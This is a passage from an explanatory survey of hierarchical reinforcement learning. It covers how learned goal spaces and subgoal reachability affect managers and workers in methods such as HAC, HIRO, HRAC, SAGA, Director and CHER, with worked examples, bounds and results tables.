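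Without the goal autoencoder, the manager chose all 1,024 numbers of the goal directly. This worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with sparser rewards, where Hafner and colleagues think the manager's problem became too hard. The result is good evidence for compressing goals when rewards are rare, but both versions use latent goals, so it doesn't show how latent goals compare with raw-state ones.

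Hafner and colleagues also replaced Director's reward with three alternatives. Two were forms of inner product, which compares directions, and worked well, while the third, negative straight-line distance, did substantially worse. In HIRO, by contrast, replacing the distance reward with cosine similarity made most runs fail. Hafner and colleagues suggest that under an inner product, a goal can make the worker ignore some latent dimensions by setting them to zero, while a distance reward makes it match every dimension. The best reward evidently depends on the goal space, which is another reason to doubt that HIRO's learned space got a fair test with a distance reward.

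Director's ant robot starts in one of four mazes with coloured walls, senses its surroundings and body only through an onboard camera and joint sensors, and gets a reward only while it touches the target. Hafner and colleagues compared Director with DreamerV2, a flat agent that uses the same kind of world model, and Plan2Explore, a flat agent with a novelty bonus. Director learned all four mazes. DreamerV2 succeeded only in the smallest, where Plan2Explore made some early progress but often flipped the robot over. In a second set of tasks, the agent earned a reward only after stepping on all the coloured pads in the right order. Director solved versions with three to six pads, while Plan2Explore struggled with five and failed with six.

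On ordinary benchmarks, which rarely need long plans, a manager adds less. A worker trained only on the manager's goals learned many tasks but fell short of DreamerV2 on some. Adding the task reward to the worker's training closed the gap, and on 55 Atari games this version's median score was higher than DreamerV2's. Hafner and colleagues say it still isn't clear why Director works so well. Their maze experiments didn't include HIRO or any other system with raw-state goals.

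A world model can also supply a goal space that stays fixed while the system learns to set goals. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) froze a trained two-level world model, whose upper level normally searches for a good latent goal, and trained a small network to propose the goal directly. On four simulated control tasks with image inputs, success rates rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three and were unchanged on the fourth. Choosing goals also became more than 100 times faster. Because the search and the network set goals in the same latent space, the gain in success came from better goal choices.

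### Goal maps from a value function

Many recent systems learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings with no further practice. Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning (HIQL), a widely used design, gets its goal map from a value function. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how HIQL works and tests its main assumption.

HIQL trains a network to estimate V(s, g), the value of being in state s when the agent wants to reach state g. The reward is −1 at every step until the agent arrives, so the value reflects the number of steps remaining. The network first compresses s and g into a short vector, z = f(s, g), and then estimates the value from s and z, so training makes f keep whatever helps to predict the value. HIQL then freezes f and uses z as the goal. The manager learns to output the z of the state k steps later in a recorded trajectory, with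 more weight on cases where the value rose a lot. The worker learns to repeat the recorded action, given s and z, with a similar weighting. Because f also takes the current state as input, HIQL's goals are relative to that state, and the same target can have different latent goals in different places.

Taking the map from the value function is still common. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) does this with a map whose only input is the goal state. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the two policies' training signals to train the map on maze tasks, which slightly improved performance.

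Hyeon and colleagues show that a goal representation sufficient to estimate the value is not always sufficient to choose the correct action. In their example, an agent on a number line can move one step left or right. If it is at 5, goals 4 and 6 are both one step away, so both have a value of −1. A map that records only the distance, |s − g|, lets the network compute every value exactly, but it gives the worker the same input, 1, for both goals, so the worker can't choose the correct direction. A map that records s − g gives 1 for goal 4 and −1 for goal 6, so the worker can act correctly.

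They turn this into a definition. Let A be the best action, G the true goal, S the state and Z the latent goal. The map is *action-sufficient* if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0.

I is *conditional mutual information*, which here measures how much knowing the true goal would still reduce uncertainty about the best action once the state and the latent goal are known. If I is above zero, no worker can match the best policy, however much data it has. A map is *value-sufficient* if I is zero when the value V replaces A. On the number line, suppose the goal is equally likely to lie on either side at a known distance. A map that keeps only the distance is then value-sufficient but leaves one bit of uncertainty about the best action.

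For any value-sufficient map, Hyeon and colleagues prove that

I(A; G | S, Z) = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first term on the right measures how much the best action still depends on the goal when the value is known. The second measures how much of that dependence the latent goal captures. Many goals can be equally far away in different directions, and training a map to predict the value does not require it to keep them apart.

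This resembles the question behind Theorem 1, which is whether every possible action has a goal that can recover its effect. Action sufficiency concerns only the best action for each goal and uses an average instead of the worst case, so a much smaller space can satisfy it.

Hyeon and colleagues tested the idea on a 4 by 4 grid in which an agent picks up and places two cubes. The grid is small enough to compute the best actions and values exactly by exhaustive search. Across many different maps, success tracked action sufficiency much more closely than value sufficiency. A map that kept only the direction to the target succeeded even though it lost the distance, while a map that kept only the exact value failed.

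They then ran a more realistic test with OGBench, a set of offline tasks that includes moving cubes with a simulated robot arm. They gave two workers perfect intermediate goals from an optimal solution, so that bad goals from a manager could not explain any failures. The worker with a value-based map still succeeded much less often than the one whose map was trained together with its policy. The value estimates themselves were good, since they rose towards the target along most of the optimal path.

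Hyeon and colleagues instead train the map with the worker's own objective, predicting the recorded action. They prove that if the worker's loss is within ε of the lowest possible, the missing information about the action is at most ε. The proof assumes recordings of optimal behaviour, which real datasets don't contain, and the weighting towards good actions only approximates such recordings.

The table gives success rates on cube tasks for four kinds of goal. "Play" and "noisy" are two types of recording.

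| Goal given to the worker | Two cubes, play | Two cubes, noisy | Three cubes, play | Three cubes, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Autoencoder | 0.35 | not reported | 0.24 | not reported |
| Value-based map | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Map trained with the worker | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The value-based map was not clearly better than raw states, and with three cubes and play data it was worse. The map trained with the worker outperformed the other goal spaces in every column. It also raised success from 0.01 to 0.28 with four cubes and play data, and from 0.05 to 0.53 on a cube task with image observations, although the image results average only three runs. A manager didn't always help. On two cubes with play data, a flat method scored 0.69, well above every hierarchical method.

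Raw states are action-sufficient by construction because they discard nothing, but they performed worse than the map trained with the worker. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to the manager having to predict a large target full of irrelevant details. The autoencoder has a milder form of the same problem because it must reconstruct the whole goal. A good latent goal therefore has to keep what the worker needs and leave out what the manager can't predict. Hyeon and colleagues leave the best balance between the two as an open problem.

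## Why managers propose goals the worker cannot reach

Even a goal space that keeps the right variables consists mostly of goals the worker can't reach in time. The manager may choose any point in the space, but the worker has only c steps to get there. In ten steps, the ant moves perhaps a unit or two. HIRO's limits allow goals of up to 10 units either way in x and in y, a square of 400 square units. If the ant can walk two units in any direction, it can reach a circle of about 12.6 square units, or about 3% of that square.

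The share of the goal space that the worker can reach shrinks with every added dimension. Suppose the worker can reach half of the allowed range on each axis, and that the axes are independent. It can then reach 25% of a two-dimensional goal space but only about 0.003% of a 15-dimensional one, the size HIRO uses for the ant. If the goal space includes all 29 of the ant's state variables, as in HAC, the share is about two in a billion. Real reachable regions aren't boxes, and some axes are much easier than others, so these figures only show the trend.

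A large goal space is slow to search, and it also contains many goals whose values the manager's critic can get wrong. The critic learns from stored decisions and has to extrapolate for goals far from any of them. The manager's policy is trained to move towards the goals the critic rates highest, which draws it to goals the critic overrates. If 1,000 untested goals are equally bad and the critic's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the critic will overrate its top-rated goal by about 3.2 on average.

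In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimates tend to correct themselves. The agent tries the overrated action, gets a poor result, and the critic lowers its estimate. Relabelling weakens this correction. HIRO and HAC replace the goal in the record before the manager trains on it, so the failure may never lower the critic's estimate of the goal that caused it.

The harm done by a distant goal depends on the worker's reward. HIRO's worker gets more reward the closer it moves to its goal, so "ten units north" can have the same effect as "one unit north", and the main drawback is that the manager must search through many equivalent goals. HAC's worker gets no guidance from a goal it never reaches. Obstacles also make some goals unreachable. From (8, 0), halfway along the first arm of the maze, the goal "eight units north" is a point inside the wall.

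### How the founding updates treat distant goals

FuN's goals are directions with no length, so none can be too far away, but the agent may be unable to move in a given direction. When the advantage is positive, FuN turns the goal towards a displacement that took place, which the worker can evidently produce from that state. When the advantage is negative, FuN turns the goal away from that displacement, whether or not the new direction is any more feasible. In a large latent space, the game's state may never have moved in most directions. FuN therefore learns to set reachable goals only from outcomes that beat the critic's prediction, which are scarce early in a game with few rewards.

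HIRO trains its critic mostly on goals near real outcomes, because most of its candidate goals are scattered around the change the ant achieved. But the scatter is several times wider than the distance the ant is likely to walk in ten steps, and HIRO can also keep the original goal. If the worker responds the same way to "ten units north" and "one unit north", both goals fit the stored torques equally well. The critic therefore has some data on distant goals, but the manager receives no penalty when the worker misses one.

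HAC's hindsight actions are stricter and give the manager no data on goals more than H worker actions away. Levy and colleagues describe this gap as the most serious flaw in training on hindsight alone, because the manager can still output any state as a goal. If the critic happens to assign higher values to distant goals, the manager will start setting them, even though the worker has never trained on goals like that.

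### Subgoal testing

HAC fills the gap by testing some of the manager's goals and punishing the ones that the worker misses.

1. After the manager sets a goal, HAC decides at random whether to test it, with a probability of 0.3.
2. During a test, every level below the manager follows its current policy exactly, without exploration noise.
3. If the worker misses the goal within H actions, the manager's replay buffer receives a record with the original goal, a reward of −H and a discount factor of 0.
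4. HAC also stores the usual hindsight action record, whether or not it tested the goal.

In the toy robot example, with H = 5, the manager sets an ambitious goal g₂ from state s₂, and the robot gets only as far as s₃. If this was a test, the manager's record is "from s₂, set the goal g₂, end in s₃", with a reward of −5 and a discount of 0. The critic's training target is therefore −5 and does not include the value of s₃. Including it would make the target depend on where the current worker ends up when it misses a goal, which would bring back the non-stationarity that hindsight actions remove.

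Levy and colleagues limit the critic's output to the range from −H to 0 and set the penalty for missing a tested goal at −H, the lowest value the critic can give. Goals that the worker reached in hindsight should then always get higher values than goals that were too far away.

Testing affects the critic's values in three ways, depending on how far the goal lies from the current state.

| The goal is | Records the critic trains on | Value it learns |
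|---|---|---|
| More than H actions away, even for a perfect worker | Penalties only | −H |
| Within H actions, and the current worker can reach it | Almost entirely hindsight records | About what hindsight alone would give |
| Within H actions, but the current worker can't reach it yet | Hindsight records and some penalties | An average of the two, closer to the hindsight value |

For the last row, suppose ten hindsight records give a goal a value of −2 and two failed tests give it −5. With an average of −2.5, the manager will prefer a route of the same length that the worker can already follow, but it won't rule out the harder one. Levy and colleagues expect hindsight records to outnumber penalties because every decision produces a hindsight record, while only a failed test produces a penalty.

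Levy and colleagues ran two ablations with three-level agents. Without any goal testing, the managers always learned to set goals that the level below couldn't reach within H actions. The critic assigned these goals high values, as expected from the argument about missing data. Some levels then had to learn very long sequences of actions, which the hierarchy is supposed to prevent.

The other ablation penalised every missed goal, including those missed while exploring, and it also did significantly worse. Levy and colleagues think the managers became too cautious and set nearby goals that the worker could still reach despite the noise. HAC's exploration makes this plausible. Each level picks 20% of its actions completely at random and adds noise to the rest, so a worker with ten actions has only about an 11% chance of avoiding a fully random one, and the penalty mostly reflects the noise.

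A version of HAC for small grid worlds needs no tests because it keeps a table of values and starts every entry at a pessimistic level, so a goal looks bad until experience shows otherwise. This is harder with a neural network, where raising the value of one goal also changes the values of goals that the agent has never tried.

### One useless dimension

Subgoal testing suggests that a manager can learn which goals to avoid, but that gets harder when the goal space has an unnecessary dimension. In *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) took a goal space that worked well and damaged it in controlled ways to imitate the faults of a learned one. They trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a target, and to pick up an object and place it somewhere. The original goals were the x, y and z coordinates of the target. They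 compared a two-level HAC agent with a single-level agent that trains with hindsight goals but has no manager.

- **Rotation.** They rotated two of the axes by up to 45 degrees, so that each goal number mixed two coordinates. This made no difference to either agent.
- **Noise.** A small amount of random noise slowed the single-level agent and barely affected HAC.
- **An extra dimension.** They added a fourth number that was always 0. The single-level agent learned as before. HAC, which had converged after 10 epochs of training, did not converge within 100.

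The fourth number reproduces a common fault in learned representations. A variational autoencoder with more outputs than it needs to represent the data leaves some unused. An unused output stays near a constant and carries no information about the state, but the manager still has to choose a value for it.

To find out which policy was failing, Dwiel and colleagues removed the fourth number from the manager's own target and left it only in the goals the manager set for the worker. HAC still failed in all ten trials. They concluded that the manager was failing because it had to learn that only a small part of its action space was valid. They had included both of HAC's remedies, hindsight actions and a penalty for goals the worker can't achieve, but these weren't enough.

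A goal can become harder to reach when it includes a number the worker can't change. In the experiment, the manager could set each number between −0.1 and 0.1, and the worker succeeded if the total distance to the goal was at most 0.1. The worker can't change the fourth number, which stays at 0. If the manager sets it to 0.08, the gripper has to come within √(0.1² − 0.08²) = 0.06 of the target in x, y and z, so the success region has only 22% of the volume it would have with the fourth number set to 0. If the manager sets the fourth number to 0.1, the gripper has to hit the target exactly.

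But the geometry alone doesn't explain a complete failure. If the manager picked the fourth number uniformly at random from its range, the success region would keep 59% of its volume on average, and the worker would still reach a fair number of goals. It seems more likely that the manager pushed the number to the end of its range, where hardly any attempt succeeds. A critic with no accurate data there could cause that, but Dwiel and colleagues don't report which goals the manager chose.

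Dwiel and colleagues' finding is also hard to reconcile with that of Levy and colleagues, whose simulated ants learned with goals covering the whole state. The hand-set thresholds in Levy and colleagues' method, HAC, may explain the difference, since they can be wide for variables that don't matter. Dwiel and colleagues used a single distance over all the variables, so any error in the useless one left less room for error in the others.

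### Limiting the manager to nearby goals

HAC's penalty discourages bad goals after the manager has proposed them. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) instead restricts the manager to goals that the worker can reach within the horizon c. The paper's system is called HRAC, short for hierarchical reinforcement learning with a k-step adjacency constraint, where k equals c.

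HRAC measures the distance from one state to another as the number of steps the fastest possible policy takes to get there. This *shortest transition distance*, unlike straight-line distance, accounts for walls and can differ between the outward and return journeys. The *adjacent region* of a state contains every goal at most c steps away.

Zhang and colleagues prove that restricting the manager to goals within c steps of the current state does not worsen its results if the environment is deterministic, the worker is perfect and every state is reachable from every other. The manager can replace any distant goal with the state at step c of the shortest path to it. The first c steps of that path are also the shortest path to the replacement goal, because a quicker way there would shorten the whole path. A perfect worker therefore takes the same c actions for either goal, and the manager gets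 the same result.

If the ant walks 0.1 units per step, "ten units north" along a clear corridor has the same effect over ten steps as "one unit north". Limiting the manager to reachable goals therefore removes none of its options and leaves far fewer goals to search. The theorem doesn't cover an untrained worker, which may respond quite differently to the two goals. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is a strong condition in tasks like *Ant Fall*, where a block pushed into the chasm presumably stays there.

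In a random environment, the restriction has a price. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) calculated a limit on it in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Aiming at a distant goal now leads to several possible places, each with some probability. The restricted manager imitates this by drawing one of those places at random and setting it as the goal. But the worker may miss that goal too, so the final outcomes differ somewhat from the original ones. The largest difference in the probability of any outcome is the *transition mismatch rate*, μ. The loss in value is then at most

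μcR / (2(1 − γ)²),

where R is the largest reward per step. (Zhang and colleagues write the bound as a sum of two terms, which simplifies to this.) The largest value the manager could possibly earn is cR/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a fraction μ/(2(1 − γ)) of it, or 50μ when γ = 0.99. The bound guarantees a loss of no more than 10% only if μ is 0.002 or less.

Suppose that aiming at a distant goal takes the ant to place A 80% of the time and to place B 20% of the time, and that aiming directly at A or B succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends at the other place. The restricted manager then reaches A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so μ is at least 0.06. The bound allows a loss of three times the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. In a deterministic environment μ is 0, and the bound matches the earlier theorem. The proof also assumes that the manager's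 reward depends only on where the worker starts and ends. This assumption fits a maze better than *Ant Gather*, where the ant can hit a bomb on the way.

Computing the true distance is about as hard as training a perfect worker, so HRAC learns only whether two places are adjacent.

1. It divides the goal space into cells, which are 1 unit square for the ant.
2. It keeps a table with a row and a column for every cell the agent has visited. An entry becomes 1 if the agent has ever gone from one cell to the other within c steps. Because the worker keeps changing, the table combines the best results of many different workers.
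3. It trains an *adjacency network*, which maps each place to a point in another space. Adjacent places should land within a distance ε of each other, and other pairs should land further apart.
4. When the manager sets a goal more than ε from the current state in that space, HRAC adds a penalty to the manager's loss, in proportion to the excess.

When the worker misses a goal in one of HAC's tests, the penalty lowers the value of that goal without indicating a better one. HRAC's penalty is differentiable, so its gradient gives the direction in which to move the goal to bring it within reach. Zhang and colleagues found that HRAC did better than a variant that, like HAC, gave the manager a negative reward for non-adjacent goals. A variant with a perfect adjacency table, taken from the environment, did about as well as HRAC, so the learned table was evidently accurate enough. Using the table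 and network together also worked far better than training a network directly on pairs of states from stored trajectories.

HRAC learned faster than HIRO on the ant tasks and reached a higher final performance. The two were about equal on a small grid maze with dense rewards. The goal space was x and y for all of these tasks, and the gripper's x, y and z for two robot arm tasks, so none of the experiments tested HRAC in high-dimensional goal spaces, where the problem is worst. A 24 by 24 maze has at most 576 cells and about 330,000 pairs of cells, while a space of fifteen dimensions with ten divisions each would have 10¹⁵ cells. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a full table of pairs is impractical in a very large space and suggest compressing the state first.

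They also tested robustness by adding random noise to the ant's x and y position at every step, and HRAC's final performance hardly changed on two of the three tasks. The noise was mild, since even at the highest level, a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the errors would add up to only about 0.3 units over ten steps, which is a third of a cell. The result shows that HRAC tolerates a little randomness, but it is little evidence about environments with a large μ.

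### Training the manager against a discriminator

HRAC's table records what any past worker could do. *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2022) focuses on what the current worker can do. Its system, SAGA, adds a second network called a *discriminator*. The training is adversarial, meaning that two networks with opposite objectives improve each other.

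The discriminator receives a state and a goal and estimates whether the goal came from HIRO's relabelling or directly from the manager. The manager trains on two objectives, a high value from its critic and a high score from the discriminator. Relabelled goals are the ones that best explain past behaviour under the current worker, so a manager that imitates them should set goals that this worker can carry out. The manager only has to choose goals from a similar distribution, not copy any particular relabelled goal. Wang and colleagues give the adversarial objective a small weight, 0.001, and warn that with a very large one the manager would learn more slowly from its rewards and might explore less.

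They also measured the distance between the manager's goals and the worker's position c steps later. The table shows the results after 5 million steps, averaged over ten runs, with that distance in brackets. The scores are success rates, except on *Ant Gather*, where they are average rewards. LESSON, the learned goal space based on slow features, has no distances because its goals aren't in the same units.

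| Method | Ant Maze | Ant Maze, sparse reward | Ant Gather | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 0.93 (2.79) | 0.92 (2.13) | 2.72 (1.65) | 0.72 (2.62) | 0.47 (2.49) |
| HRAC | 0.83 (3.41) | 0.75 (4.38) | 2.19 (3.59) | 0.06 (4.95) | 0.11 (4.10) |
| HIRO | 0.54 (10.74) | 0.29 (14.14) | 0.02 (13.71) | 0.00 (9.38) | 0.01 (11.4) |
| HIRO with SAGA's discriminator | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
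| LESSON | 0.81 | not reported | not reported | 0.62 | 0.38 |

HIRO's distance on the sparse maze was 14.14 in every run, which is the distance from the center to the corner of a square extending 10 units each way, HIRO's own limits for x and y. Most likely, the manager always asked for the far corner of its range while the ant hardly moved. As in the HLPS comparison, HIRO scored much lower here than in its own paper, so the table mostly shows a HIRO that had failed to learn. Even so, these are the goals one would expect from a critic that overrates the edges of its space.

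The standard version of SAGA builds on HRAC and keeps the adjacency constraint, so its lead over HIRO comes from both the constraint and the discriminator. Adding only the discriminator to HIRO helped a great deal on the sparse maze and very little on the ordinary one, and success on *Ant Push* stayed at zero. Removing the state from the discriminator's input lowered success from 0.72 to 0.58 on *Ant Push* and from 0.47 to 0.39 on *Ant Fall*.

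HRAC's results on these two tasks show that goals can be easier to reach and still be bad. Its goals were much closer to the ant's actual positions than HIRO's, but Wang and colleagues found that they kept sending the ant straight at the target, even though the block was in the way. None of the systems set goals that the worker fully met. On the navigation tasks, SAGA's goals were still about two to three units from where the ant ended up, while an ant needs to average only about one unit every ten steps to finish the maze in time.

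### Reachability in agents built on Director

Director's manager picks a code, and a decoder turns it into a full latent state. *Multi-Resolution Skill Discovery for HRL Agents* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) points out that the decoder ignores the agent's current state, so it can produce a realistic state that the worker cannot reach from there. In the paper's runs of Director, the worker rarely reached its goal and kept pursuing new ones as the manager set them.

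The MRSD system makes the decoder depend on the current state. It trains on pairs of states from the replay buffer that are a fixed number of steps apart. An encoder compresses each pair into a code, and the decoder learns to recover the later state from the code and the earlier state. At run time, every code the manager picks should decode to a state the agent can reach from its current one, because in every training pair the agent did reach the later state from the earlier one.

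MRSD learns separate decoders for states 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps ahead, plus one that ignores the current state, as in Director. The manager has an extra output that chooses between them. It replaces its goal every 8 steps, so a goal 64 steps ahead is deliberately out of reach. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that goals more than 8 steps ahead worked much better than goals exactly 8 steps ahead. In a toy simulation, nearby goals produced precise movement that was sensitive to mistakes in the goal, while distant goals produced smoother but less exact movement.

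This seems to contradict HRAC, but the two results are compatible if it matters more that a goal lies on a feasible path than that the worker reaches it in time. A goal 64 steps along a route the agent has travelled gives the worker a consistent direction, as do HRAC's distant goals and the nearby goals that replace them. Director's similarity reward also rises as the worker gets closer, so the worker can learn without reaching the goal. MRSD's main tests were walking, running and hopping tasks, where a distant goal mostly means "keep going". A task that requires stopping at a particular place might favour closer goals.

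MRSD beat Director on all the control tasks Sharma and colleagues tried, with three runs per task. Early in training, MRSD's manager tended to choose the decoder that ignores the current state, and later it chose the others. The state-dependent decoders may settle too early on the few movements the agent has mastered. Without the decoder that ignores the state, the manager could then choose only those movements, and the agent would stop improving.

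*DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025), short for discrete hierarchical planning, tests reachability directly. Its manager breaks a long path into shorter pieces by proposing a halfway state, then halfway states for each half, and so on. For each piece, the system simulates the worker in the world model, starting from the piece's first state and running for a fixed number of steps. If the final state is similar enough to the piece's goal, the piece counts as reachable and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0, and the manager has to divide it further.

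A plan's value is the lower of its two halves' values, discounted for each further split. If both halves are reachable, the value is 1. If one half is reachable and the other needs one more successful split, the value is γ. If any piece stays unreachable, the value is 0. The manager therefore gains nothing from a plan with even one impossible step, and does best with short plans.

DHP uses a yes-or-no check because estimated distances depend on how the agent happened to behave. An agent that wanders in circles between two neighbouring places will record a long distance between them. Like HAC's subgoal testing, the check tests whether the current worker can reach the manager's goal, but it runs inside the world model and uses no extra steps in the real environment. It therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, the check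 can accept a goal the worker cannot reach. Sharma and colleagues report higher success rates and shorter episodes than earlier methods on a navigation task with 25 rooms.

### Whether a latent space helps

A learned goal space can reduce the problem by having fewer dimensions. It can also arrange states so that distance reflects travel time, as it roughly does in HLPS's space. A simple limit on the length of a relative goal then rules out many of the unreachable goals that HRAC's constraint is meant to exclude. In raw x and y coordinates, the same limit allows goals inside walls. LESSON outperformed HRAC on *Ant Push* and *Ant Fall* without any reachability constraint, which is consistent with this advantage. SAGA then beat LESSON using hand-chosen coordinates, so a better training method can make up for a simpler goal space.

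In experiments by Dwiel and colleagues, rotating the axes of the goal space did no harm, so a latent space doesn't need dimensions that match x, y and z. But an unused dimension stopped HAC, and learned representations are prone to this fault because a designer has to choose the number of outputs without knowing how many the task needs. Full raw states have a related weakness because they include irrelevant joint angles.

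Many points in a latent goal space may match no state at all, a problem that coordinates in an open field don't have. Director's decoder reduces this risk by producing only states like those in its training data, and MRSD goes further by tying them to the current state. HRAC shows that a learned space can help even when the goals stay in raw coordinates. Its manager outputs x and y, and the adjacency network's latent space is used only to check whether the worker can reach that position.

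## Goals that work against the worker

A goal can be *adversarial* in three senses. It can be too hard for the worker to meet within the horizon. It can be unlike anything the worker has trained on, so that the worker responds erratically. Or it can come from a policy that gets more reward when the worker fails. In Levy and colleagues' runs without goal testing, goals that were too hard did real damage. The claim that unfamiliar goals cause erratic behaviour rests mostly on argument. Researchers have deliberately built goal proposers that are rewarded when the worker fails, as a way to train it.

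SAGA trains a discriminator against its manager to steer the manager towards goals the worker can carry out, so its adversarial training fits none of these senses.

### The cost the manager doesn't pay

HIRO trains its manager on the task reward alone, so missing a goal lowers the worker's reward but lowers the manager's only if it also hurts task performance.

Suppose the ant at (16, 4) walks north at 0.1 units per step, whether the goal is five units north or ten. After ten steps it is at (16, 5) either way. The worker has earned a total of −44.5 for the nearer goal and −94.5 for the farther one, but the manager has earned the same task reward in both cases, so nothing in its training favours the nearer goal.

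A distant goal harms the worker only when it changes the best response. Walking north is the best response to both goals, so the lower reward does no harm there. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) addresses a harmful case in *Bipedal Soccer*, a task for a simulated two-legged robot. The episode ends if the robot falls, so a worker that earns a negative reward at every step can lose less by falling over. The farther away its goals are, the more it gains by falling. The paper adds the largest possible distance between two goals to every reward. This keeps the reward positive, so the worker loses future reward if it falls.

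The worker learns by pursuing the manager's goals, but the manager picks them for their effect on the task, without regard to what the worker is ready to learn. HAC's penalty for missed goals and HRAC's adjacency loss discourage the manager from setting bad goals, but neither depends on how much reward the worker loses.

### Adding the worker's return to the manager's objective

Kreidieh and colleagues charge the manager directly. Their method, CHER, treats the manager and the worker as two agents, each of which is part of the other's environment. The worker trains as usual. The manager trains to maximise

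η_m + λη_w,

where η_m is the expected task return, η_w is the worker's expected intrinsic return and λ is a weight. On the ant tasks the goals are HIRO's, relative changes in the same 15 positional numbers with the same limits.

The worker's return depends on the manager's weights θ through the goals, so Kreidieh and colleagues could work out its gradient:

∇η_w = E[∇_θ g · (∂r/∂g + ∂π/∂g · ∂Q/∂a)]

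Here r is the worker's reward, π its policy and Q its critic. The term ∂r/∂g is the effect on the reward of moving the goal while the worker's action stays the same. With HIRO's reward, this term pulls the target straight towards the state the ant has just reached, equally strongly at any distance, because the slope of a distance is always 1. The other term shifts the goal so that the worker's torques change in the direction that increases Q.

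In the earlier example, the manager's critic assigns the same value to goals five and ten units north, so any positive λ favours the nearer one. If the farther goal earned more task reward, the manager would weigh that gain against λ times the worker's loss.

Vezhnevets and colleagues kept the worker's gradients out of FuN's manager so that its goals would not turn into an arbitrary code. CHER lets a gradient through, but that gradient comes from the worker's reward for meeting the goal, not from its reward for the task. CHER's goal coordinates are also fixed state variables, so the update can make goals easier but can't change what the coordinates refer to.

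In the August 2020 version of the paper, λ is a constant chosen before training, and Kreidieh and colleagues leave ways of adapting it during training to future work. They tried a range of values on *Ant Gather*:

- With λ at 0, the system is an ordinary manager–worker hierarchy.
- Small values raised the worker's intrinsic reward but made no noticeable difference to the task score.
- Moderate values slowed early learning and then gave much more efficient training.
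- Large values slowed learning further or stopped it altogether.

Kreidieh and colleagues think the last result occurred because the worker's gradient became too strong a signal for the manager. Another possible explanation is that the manager learned to set goals of zero change, since an ant with such a goal can earn nearly the full reward by standing still. But the worker's returns at large λ were not significantly better than at the best λ, which counts against this second explanation.

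With a suitable λ, CHER reached 4.10 ± 0.18 on *Ant Gather*, against 3.04 ± 0.54 for a standard hierarchy without the extra term, and its results were more consistent across ten runs. On a simulated single-lane highway, where automated cars try to smooth out stop-and-go traffic, CHER's return was 4546 ± 431, against 3852 ± 200 for the standard hierarchy. On *Ant Maze*, the two did about equally well when the target was straight ahead at (16, 0). For the harder targets, CHER converged several hundred thousand steps sooner than the standard hierarchy and needed about as much experience as HIRO, without HIRO's relabelling. In *Bipedal Soccer*, CHER needed half as many steps as HIRO, and HAC did not solve the task.

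It is safest to compare these scores only with others from the same paper. Kreidieh and colleagues' reimplementation of HIRO scored far higher than the original on *Ant Gather*, for reasons they could not identify. To make the methods more comparable, they also gave HAC relative goals and a distance-based reward, which removed two of the differences between the original HAC and HIRO.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2020) describe a more visible difference in a post about the project. An ant in a four-room maze had to reach the far corner of one of the other rooms. The standard hierarchy could reach the adjacent rooms, but when the goal was in the diagonal room, it headed straight for it and walked into the walls.

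Kreidieh and colleagues suggest that CHER works partly by giving the manager a steadier worker. They measured how much the worker's policy changed during training and found smaller changes with CHER, to a degree that depended on λ. They also prove a bound on how far the results of a given goal can shift from one training iteration to the next. If successive worker policies differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are) of at most ε, the total variation distance between the outcomes is at most

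√(2cε) · (b√p / f)^(2c),

where c is the horizon, b and f are the highest and lowest probabilities the worker gives any action, and p is an upper limit on the environment's transition probabilities. The exponent makes the bound very loose. If b√p/f is 2 and c is 10, the second factor is about a million, and the bound says nothing until ε falls below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. It also starts from the assumption that the worker changes slowly. That CHER slows the worker's changes is an experimental finding, and the theorem doesn't explain it.

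### Giving the worker a stake in the task

Giving the worker information about the task can also ease the conflict. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) does this with GCMR, a system that learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it in three ways.

One use of the learned model is to improve HIRO's relabelling. HIRO scores a candidate goal by giving the current worker the states that the old worker visited. But if the current worker's first torque differs slightly from the old worker's, it would reach a different second state, and the error grows over the horizon. GCMR instead simulates the current worker in the learned model and compares the simulated actions with the stored ones.

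GCMR also uses the model to limit the effect of unfamiliar goals. The worker's policy learns by following its critic's gradient, which can be very steep where the critic has little data, so a single unfamiliar goal can change the policy a lot. GCMR penalises gradients steeper than a limit inferred from the model, which is meant to keep the worker's behaviour changing steadily.

GCMR also uses the manager's critic to guide the worker. The model predicts the state that would follow each action, the manager's critic estimates how useful that state is for the task, and the worker favours actions with higher estimates. This gives a worker whose goal is "straight ahead" some incentive to go round a wall in its path.

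Wang, Tang and colleagues added GCMR to a system that plans through landmarks (states chosen from past experience) and keeps each goal close to the current state. They report more stable learning than with their baselines and better results than earlier methods on long tasks with sparse rewards. These results support the combined system, but they are weaker evidence that unfamiliar goals had been disrupting the worker, because a smoother critic can help training for other reasons.

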